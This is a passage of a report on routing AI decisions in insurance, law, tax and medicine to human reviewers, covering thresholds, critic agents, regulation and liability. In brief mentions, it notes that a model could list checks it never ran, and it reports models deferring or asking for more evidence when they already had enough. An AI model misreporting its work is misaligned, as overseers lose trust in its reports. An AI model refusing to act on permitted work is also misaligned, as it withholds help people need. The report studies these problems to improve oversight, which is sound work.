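| £1,000 | 85% | 75% | 20 |
| £20,000 | 99.25% | 98.75% | 400 |
| £200,000 | 99.925% | 99.875% | 4,000 |

The rule is dangerous if the estimate of p is wrong. Suppose a system reports 99.5% confidence on each of 1,000 specialist cases. At that accuracy, its errors would cost £100,000, which is less than the £150,000 needed to review every case, so the rule lets it act alone. If it is right only 80% of the time, it makes 200 errors, which cost £4 million. Reviewers who caught only 60% of those errors would have cut the total cost to £1.75 million, including their time. The estimate of p should therefore come from tests on similar cases.

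A firm should check how a model decides whether to escalate a case before leaving that decision to it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models tasks such as predicting whether a lender would approve a loan. They told the models how accurate a simple prediction rule was on similar cases, then asked whether to act or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated about half the time when the rule was 53% accurate, while GPT-5-nano escalated about half the time when the rule was 91% accurate. Newer models have replaced both.

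The researchers then stated that an error was four times as bad as escalating, which means the model should escalate when its accuracy is below 75%. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 65% of the time without this information, 76% with it, and 87% when it also reasoned for longer. Ordinary software that compares a tested accuracy with the threshold would apply the rule correctly every time.

### Answering fewer cases to make fewer errors

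In selective prediction, a system answers only when a score, such as its stated confidence, is above a threshold. Raising the threshold means it answers fewer cases and, if the score is informative, gets a smaller share of those wrong. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on the tradeoff between making errors and rejecting cases.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured this trade-off for 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audits. One audit question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. If an agent answers a share c of the cases and gets a share a of those right, and reviewers get a share h of the rest right, the overall success rate is

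$$S = ca + (1 - c)h$$

The researchers assumed reviewers would be right 90% of the time. They used half the cases to choose each agent's confidence threshold and the other half to check whether the agent and its reviewers together reached a target of 76%.

| Model | Right without review | Cases sent to a person | Right with review | Target confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | Yes |
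| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | Only with full review |

Newer models have replaced all five models. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review because its confidence was a less reliable guide to which answers were right. GLM-5.2's result was too close to the target to confirm with 375 test cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five levels of confidence, and none gave a usable threshold.

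These results fall far short of what an insurer would need if each error cost £20,000. The best agents were right only 83.7% of the time, even on the half of the cases where they were most confident. No threshold could raise overall success above 90%, because the researchers assumed that human reviewers would succeed no more often than that.

### Guarantees that hold only on average

Conformal prediction uses past cases to turn a model's scores into a guarantee. Suppose a claims model gives a probability to each of three outcomes: covered, partly covered and excluded. An insurer runs the model on 99 past claims and notes the probability the model gave to the right outcome each time. For a 90% guarantee, the insurer finds the cut-off that 90 of those 99 probabilities meet. On each new claim, the insurer keeps every outcome that meets the cut-off. As long as new claims come from the same mix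 as the old ones, the outcomes it keeps will include the right one at least 90% of the time.

The system can act if only one outcome has a probability above a set cut-off. If more than one does, the case goes to a person. Suppose the cut-off is 30%, and the model gives a claim a 62% chance of being covered, a 35% chance of being excluded and a 3% chance of being partly covered. Two outcomes remain, so a person decides the claim. A weak model leaves more outcomes open. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), the small model Qwen3-14B was left with about three possible answers per medical question.

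The guarantee covers all claims together, so the error rate among claims with one remaining outcome can be higher than 10%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) instead limits the error rate among the answers a system gives. The method estimates that rate from past cases, allows for chance, and picks the threshold that lets the system answer the most cases within the limit.

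Both guarantees can hold overall but fail for specialist cases. Suppose 95% of an insurer's claims are routine, and the remaining outcomes include the right one for 92% of routine claims but only 52% of specialist ones. The overall figure is still 90%, which meets the guarantee. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) warns of this pattern and notes that no method can guarantee exact reliability for each case without strong assumptions. The overall guarantee can also fail if the mix of cases changes, as it might after a storm.

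An insurer can calibrate specialist claims separately, but a 99.25% guarantee requires at least 133 past specialist claims. With fewer, the method can't rule out any outcome, so every specialist claim goes to a person. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found that a guarantee for Alzheimer's forecasts held on average but failed for high-risk patients. Adjusting the method fixed this for most high-risk groups, but not for the rarest, some of which had fewer than 20 patients to calibrate on.

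### Fixed triggers

A fixed trigger sends a case to a person because of a fact about the case, however confident the model is.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low model confidence | Cases where the model's doubt shows | Confident failures |
| Claim size | Expensive errors | Small claims with unusual clauses |
| Jurisdiction | Places where the law is unsettled or unusual | Difficult facts under settled law |
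| Missing documents | Gaps in a known checklist | Facts that nobody thought to list |
| Authority limit | Decisions that need a more senior person | Errors below the limit |

A limit on claim size is a simple version of the routing rule, because errors on larger claims usually cost more. An authority limit, by contrast, applies even if the answer is certainly right, because the firm has reserved the decision for someone senior.

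The underwriting prototype in *Governing the Edge* was designed to escalate submissions to a person based on fixed rules or low confidence. The fixed rules applied if, for example, a property was insured for more than $10 million, a fleet had more than 20 vehicles, or a driver had at least two major violations in three years. The prototype handled all six scenarios involving these rules correctly, but only two of the four that it should have escalated because of low confidence.

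The test had only 20 invented scenarios, so it can't settle which kind of trigger is better. One scenario shows how a fixed rule can help. A courier firm's main driver had been caught driving under the influence, driven recklessly and caused an accident. Claude Sonnet, working from a single prompt, overlooked this and quoted a premium of $5,200. The prototype counted three violations and stopped. Across all 20 scenarios, however, the single prompt was right slightly more often (75% versus 70%) because it did better on those that required judgment.

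A trigger that rarely fires can also look good while missing most errors. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested an agent that was right on 39 of 60 cases. An escalation rule based mainly on disagreement between the agent and a separate fraud classifier sent two cases to a person, and the agent was wrong on both. The rule missed the other 19 errors, even though the researchers had designed it after seeing the results. A firm should therefore measure what share of all errors a trigger catches, as well as how often it is right when it fires.

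The safest order is to apply the fixed triggers first and use confidence only for the cases that remain.

### A critic that checks every case

*Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (February 2026) describes a system that sends every case to a person. One agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 (since superseded), drafts a recommendation. A second agent, running the same model, sceptically checks the draft against the submission and the insurer's guidelines. The first agent can revise its draft once, and an underwriter makes the binding decision.

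Besides cutting hallucinations by two thirds, the critic raised accuracy across 500 cases from 92% to 96%, with the largest gain on complex ones:

| Cases | Number | Right without critic | Right with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100 | 98% | 99% |
| Medium | 250 | 93% | 97% |
| Complex | 150 | 85% | 93% |

In one case, a restaurant stated on its application that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed cocktails. The first agent missed this and the critic caught it. The critic added $0.26 per case, or $130 in total, and prevented about 20 wrong decisions. That is about $6.50 per error prevented, far less than a typical underwriting mistake would cost.

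Leaving binding decisions to people is sensible, but underwriters spent only 5 to 10 minutes on each recommendation, compared with about two hours to handle a case from scratch. As with claims letters, that leaves them little time to look for omissions.

Using the same model in both roles is a weakness because the critic may overlook what the first agent overlooked. In one case, both missed that a nursery on the premises triggered a special rule. A critic model from another company might do better, as one did slightly in the Stanford medical cases. The study also didn't test a second attempt by the first agent without a critic, so some of the gain may come from doing the work twice.

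The critic did make the system better at recognising unfamiliar work. With the critic, the system deferred to a person on all 20 cases from types of business it hadn't been set up for, compared with four without the critic. But with only 20 cases, the true rate of failing to defer could be as high as about 14%. The researchers describe their results as upper bounds, because the cases were tidier than real submissions.

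An insurer that can't review every case thoroughly could spend more time on those where the critic's objections remain unresolved, though the study didn't test this.

### Evidence from law, tax and medicine

Language models often choose a wrong summary of a legal decision when the right one is missing. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave models passages from American court opinions and asked which of five summaries described the decision in a cited case, with "none" as a sixth option. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the right summary with a similar one from another case. Six generative models picked a summary in 38 to 86% of these questions. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30%, but it also declined 26% of the questions that included the right summary.

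Requiring two models to agree worked better than relying on one. When Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a second model, pplx-decider, agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, but unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. On these figures, the check is worthwhile if a wrong citation does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as an unnecessary review. A lawyer who risks a fine for citing the wrong case would presumably put the ratio much higher.

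Tax systems also need to decline when the facts conflict. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) altered American tax cases so that a fact was missing or two facts contradicted each other. One altered case had a married couple filing both jointly and separately. GPT-5 mini ignored the conflict and returned $6,621, the right answer for filing separately.

The four most accurate models usually declined when a fact was missing. But when two facts conflicted, they still gave the original answer 63 to 76% of the time. When asked in a separate request only to check the facts, they caught 75 to 83% of the contradictions. Making the system decline whenever this check found a conflict lowered accuracy on sound cases by at most about 5 points. These models are now out of date, but any firm can afford to try the check.

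Evidence on other financial work is thinner. *FinAbstain* (2026) describes a forecasting system that can ask for more evidence or call in a person, but presents its results only to illustrate the idea.

In medicine, a system that doesn't answer can either ask for a missing fact or hand the patient to a clinician. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three models the same 200 sets of facts, drawn from 50 synthetic patients. The models' choices of action differed in 137 of them. When the models had all the available evidence, Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for more in half the cases, while Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92%. If a hospital changed models but kept the same instructions, its clinicians could therefore have far more or far fewer cases to handle.

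Doctors also seem more willing than models to admit that a question is beyond them. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians grading answers abstained more often as the questions got harder. Models used the option to abstain differently, and a model that rarely abstains gives a hospital little help in deciding what to review. But a system that defers too readily can withhold well-supported advice and delay care, according to *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*.

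### When there aren't enough reviewers

A routing rule works only if someone has time to review the cases. Suppose a firm handles 10,000 cases a month and sends 20% of them to people, who need 20 minutes for each. The reviews take about 667 hours a month. Five reviewers with 120 hours each have only 600, so the backlog grows by about 200 cases a month. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises firms to state the expected number of cases as well as the percentage.

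In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) worked out the lowest-cost policy when cases have to wait for an expert. As the queue grows, the policy lets the system decide cases alone at lower accuracy, because each new case sent for review delays the others. This makes sense for routine work but is risky for specialist claims. After a flood, the queue could fill with the claims the system handles worst, and the policy would then let it decide more of them without review. An insurer would do better to bring in more reviewers or let routine cases wait.

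When time is short, reviewers should start with the cases where each minute of review prevents the most expected loss. The expected loss prevented by a review is d(1 − p)C, where d is the share of errors reviewers catch, p is the chance that the system is right, and C is the cost of an error. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors. A 10-minute review of a case with a 5% chance of a £2,000 error saves £6 a minute on average. A 40-minute review of a case with a 2% chance of a £50,000 error saves £15 a minute. Reviewers should therefore start with the £50,000 case, even though the system is more likely to be right about it.

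Saketos and colleagues also point out that the system learns whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. If it wrongly appears reliable on one kind of case, it stops sending those cases to experts, and nobody discovers the mistake. Their method uses a cautious estimate of accuracy until experts have reviewed enough cases. The sample checks used to monitor a system after launch also guard against this problem.

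### What a useful handover contains

A reviewer who receives only a transcript has to work out what the problem is before starting to solve it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five things that a handover should include. For the claim about the burst pipe and the flooded river, they might be:

- **The original request:** whether the policy covers the bedroom ceiling and the kitchen floor.
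- **Progress so far:** the system has found the pipe provision, the flood exclusion and the exception for pipe leaks.
- **The reason for stopping:** nothing in the file shows which water reached the kitchen.
- **The current state:** the ceiling claim is ready for a decision, the floor claim is not, and the owner hasn't yet sent the photographs.
- **A suggested next step:** send an adjuster to inspect the kitchen.

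The list of completed steps should come from the software's logs, because a model could list checks that it never ran. Staff should also be able to add notes. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) found that combining workers' reports with system records produced more useful handovers than either source alone. The workers' reports included strategy that the records lacked. The experiment scored the handovers but didn't test whether the next person did better work.

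The system should also label each handover with a standard reason. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) suggests categories such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies and lack of authority. If the most common reason is insufficient evidence, improving the claims form may help the firm more than improving the model.

Passing on information doesn't ensure that the reviewer understands it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) looked at handover tools from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce. All three pass on the conversation or a summary of it, but none was shown to check what the recipient had understood. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises having reviewers write down their own view first, which would reveal any gaps in their understanding. It also recommends naming the person who is responsible for each decision and making sure that they have the authority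 to stop or change it.

A firm also has to decide what happens if nobody responds. CHAP lets an agent ask a person a short question and use a default answer if no reply comes in time. Using a default is reasonable when the agent is checking which of two orders a customer wants to cancel. For a disputed insurance claim, the default should be to keep the case open and alert someone else.

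## What do regulators and professional bodies require, and who pays for errors?

As of December 2026, the main rules on AI in insurance, law, finance and medicine mostly let firms decide how accurate a system must be. None of them clearly requires separate accuracy results for difficult cases, and their definitions of human oversight don't rule out merely skimming the system's output. When an error causes a loss, the firm that used the system usually pays first and may recover little from the vendor.

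### What the rules ask for

| Rule | Status | Testing | Human review | Disclosure | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| US insurance commissioners' model bulletin | Adopted by 23 states and Washington, D.C. | Expected | Depends on the risk | Expected | Expected |
| FINRA (US brokers) | Existing rules apply | Suggested | Supervision required | No general AI rule | Prompt logs suggested |
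| FCA (UK financial firms) | Existing rules apply | Firms must monitor customers' outcomes | No general AI rule | No general AI rule | Evidence of outcomes |
| American Bar Association opinion | Advisory | Can reduce the review needed | Depends on the task | Sometimes | No specific rule |
| FDA exemption for clinical decision support | In force | No FDA test | Clinician must be able to check the reasoning | Basis of the advice, to the clinician | No specific rule |

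The EU AI Act reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* says that in finance these are systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for these uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which can include medical devices.

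Much expert work falls outside the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page excludes systems that manage health insurance claims, because they check whether a claim is valid instead of assessing or pricing a risk. Property insurance isn't on the list, so these duties wouldn't apply to a system that handled the claim about the burst pipe and the flooded river. They also generally don't apply to a law firm's research tool, because the Act's category for legal work covers systems that courts use.

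Some of the Commission's distinctions depend on how well people check a system's output. A chatbot that answers a benefits official's legal questions about a particular application is high-risk, but a system that summarises medical reports for the same official can be exempt because the official must review the relevant information in the reports. An official who read only the summary could miss a doubt the model left out.

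American insurers are regulated by the states. The state regulators' national association, the NAIC, issued a model bulletin in December 2023, under which an insurer should keep a written programme for governing its AI, including systems it buys from vendors. Mills (2026), in *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026*, reports that 23 states and Washington, D.C. had adopted the bulletin by early 2026. Existing insurance law still applies, so an insurer can't excuse wrongly denying a claim by blaming its software.

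Regulators have also been testing a questionnaire for examining insurers' AI, in a 12-state pilot that began in March 2026 (Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*, 2026). The questionnaire covers how a company validates its systems, monitors their performance and records changes to them (PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*). Life insurers wanted to exclude algorithms that don't make decisions on their own, but regulators refused because such systems still influence decisions, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026). An insurer therefore can't avoid these questions by having a person sign off on the AI's output.

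The questionnaire gathers information but doesn't set a standard. At a February meeting, regulators discussed wording clarifying that its governance questions were not meant to create new requirements (NAIC). They hoped to adopt a final version at their fall national meeting. California is separately asking insurers how they use AI and planning a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

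FINRA, which oversees American brokers, applies its existing rules to AI. Its *GenAI* page cites Rule 3110, which requires a firm to have a reasonably designed system of supervision. FINRA's December 2025 oversight report adds suggestions about testing and monitoring, and lists prompt logs only among the practices a firm "may want to consider". Archive Intel, a vendor, notes that some commentators have misread the report as requiring firms to keep prompts and drafts.

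Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan to write separate rules for AI. Its Consumer Duty already requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers and to check whether some groups do worse than others. Its senior managers regime makes named executives accountable for parts of the business, including any that use AI.

The main national guidance for American lawyers is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024. It applies existing duties of competence, confidentiality, candour and supervision to AI. Under the opinion, lawyers must verify a tool's output, with the amount of checking depending on the tool and the task, and in some cases must tell the client they are using AI. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own professional rules. Some judges go further and require lawyers to disclose AI use or certify that they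 have checked the output. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule but decided against it in 2024.

A 2016 US law exempts some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on it. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on this exemption and said it would not enforce the device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

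### Do any rules require results on difficult cases?

The EU AI Act's documentation rules require accuracy figures for a high-risk system overall and for the groups of people it is meant for, but not for different levels of difficulty. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the system must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". The company that develops it must state its accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that the Act sets no minimum accuracy.

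The paper's example is an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app could score about as well by telling every user they didn't have it. The share of melanomas the app found would reveal this problem, but separate results for men and women would not. The researchers also warn that a test set can mislead if it doesn't represent easy and hard cases in the right proportions.

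Even when the proportions are right, accuracy figures can hide poor performance on specialist cases. Suppose an insurer's high-risk system performs like the current model in the upgrade example, which got only 60% of specialist cases right. The developer could truthfully declare 96% accuracy, and if specialist applications were spread evenly across age groups and sexes, each group's figure would also be about 96%.

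Technical standards could fill this gap, but most are late. The European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to describe procedures and leave acceptable error rates to developers. *Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes tests under "difficult or imperfect conditions". Those conditions could include specialist cases, but a developer could also satisfy the checklist by testing only with blurred scans and missing data.

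FINRA's report comes closest to addressing the right problem. It suggests tests to find situations in which a model may be inconsistent or unreliable, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). A firm that took this seriously would test the model separately on specialist work, but the report doesn't require this.

The FCA's duty to compare outcomes between groups of customers may help firms find errors when members of a group share the feature that makes their cases difficult. For example, people who have already drawn flexibly from a pension face an unusual contribution limit. A firm that compared their outcomes with other customers' might discover that its system gave them the standard limit.

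The American Bar Association's opinion says a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts need not read them all if the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set and found them accurate. This could encourage too much trust in the tool's average accuracy. By the rule of three, 50 accurate summaries are still consistent with an error rate as high as about 6%. If only one contract in 100 has an unusual termination clause, a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing none. The lawyer should deliberately add unusual contracts to the sample.

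### Could a quick check count as human oversight?

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Only remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, needs confirmation from two people. The article sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't require reviewers to form their own view first.

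The firm that uses the system has further duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says overseers must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The firm must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses the system to help make decisions about them. Someone could argue that a reviewer with five minutes per case lacks the necessary support, but that argument won't be tested before the duties apply.

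An Effective Altruism Forum post, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, argues that Article 14 ignores the problems research has found with human review. This is overstated, since Article 14 mentions automation bias. But the experiment in Pakistan, where wrong advice misled even doctors trained to question AI, supports the broader criticism.

Better evidence of oversight would show what reviewers do. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* says an organisational chart isn't enough. It recommends naming the reviewer and recording what they can decide, what triggers their intervention and where they send difficult cases. But a firm could keep that record for a reviewer who approves everything, so a regulator could learn more by asking firms what share of planted errors their reviewers catch in the time they normally have.

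The FDA's exemption has a similar weakness. A clinician can read every source behind a recommendation and agree with it, yet not notice that the software failed to recommend a second test.

### Who bears the loss?

Suppose an insurer's system wrongly denies a valid $50,000 flood claim, and a reviewer approves the denial. The insurer still owes the $50,000, because its contract is with the policyholder. In many American states, it may owe more if it handled the claim in bad faith. In the Washington case about the water heater, the insurer's failure to investigate the state's law counted against it. A firm that relied on a model without checking the law could face the same argument.

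The insurer might then try to recover the money from the vendor. Software contracts commonly disclaim any promise of accurate output and cap the vendor's liability, often at a year's fees. If the insurer pays the vendor $100,000 a year and the system wrongly denies 40 such claims before anyone notices, the insurer owes $2 million and could recover at most $100,000 under that cap. Such a cap gives the vendor little financial reason to prevent rare, expensive errors.

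Large buyers may be able to negotiate a higher liability cap for specific failures. They can also ask for notice before the model changes, access to logs, and a right to withdraw if the system fails an agreed test on specialist cases. A vendor will probably be more willing to promise a level of performance on agreed test cases than to promise that every answer will be right.

Professionals remain responsible for work they sign. To win a malpractice suit, a client generally has to show that the professional's work fell below the standard of a competent practitioner and caused a loss. Using AI doesn't lower that standard. An employer usually pays for an employee's negligence, but a lawyer or doctor can still face personal discipline. Omissions may be harder to prove than invented citations, because the client needs an expert to say what a complete answer would have contained.

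The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake concerned a small refund from Air Canada. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer.

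In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. It rejected the idea that Moffatt should have checked one part of the airline's website against another. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a routine question. But its reasoning applies more strongly to expert-level requests, because customers are even less able to check those answers.

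A person who acts on a general chatbot's advice has less protection than an authorised adviser's client. In the UK, a client who overpays into a pension because of the adviser's mistake can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but someone who relied on a general chatbot usually can't, because its developer isn't an authorised financial firm.

Injured patients in the EU may soon have a stronger claim against developers. New product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, so a person injured by defective software won't have to prove that its developer was careless. The rules cover injury and property damage but not purely financial losses, so they would help a patient harmed by a missed diagnosis more than a client with an unexpected tax bill.

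US liability policy may also change. In November 2026, officials on the president's AI task force recommended easing liability to encourage companies to disclose information about AI (Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). Disclosing a failure could help others avoid it, but if the protection also covered claims by injured customers, those customers would bear more of the loss.

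### Insurance against AI errors

A firm's existing insurance may not cover AI errors. Professional liability policies generally cover mistakes in professional services, whatever tool the professional used, unless an exclusion applies. Some insurers have begun adding exclusions for AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a much broader exclusion that extends to professional liability.

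Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London for losses from underperforming AI tools. Armilla gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%.

A trigger based on average accuracy could miss a capability cliff. If the current model in the upgrade example started getting every specialist case wrong, its overall accuracy would fall only from 96% to 93%, and a policy that pays out when accuracy falls to 85% would pay nothing. A firm that buys such cover should ask for a separate trigger for specialist work, based on the difficulty tiers from its own tests.

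### Would stricter rules delay useful tools?

Industry groups argue that more documentation would slow adoption of tools that help customers. In a letter collected by the NAIC, one commenter asks regulators to drop the questionnaire's section on model data, calling it an "overly burdensome manual process". In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment mostly postponed this problem rather than fixing it.

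Delaying approval of a good AI system could leave patients with worse advice, since many systems outscored generalist doctors on the Stanford cases. If a tool would prevent ten serious errors a month, a six-month wait for approval would let 60 of them happen. Rules that require the same paperwork for a scheduling tool as for one that recommends treatment waste effort that could go into testing.

But this argument is much weaker against a requirement to test specialist cases. A firm can test the system on 300 such cases from closed files before launch, for perhaps $60,000. It can also launch the system for routine work while specialists keep handling the rest, so customers don't have to wait for the benefits. A rule that required firms to report critical errors by difficulty tier, and to measure how many of those errors reviewers catch, would require less paperwork than many current proposals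 and give regulators more information about the risk.
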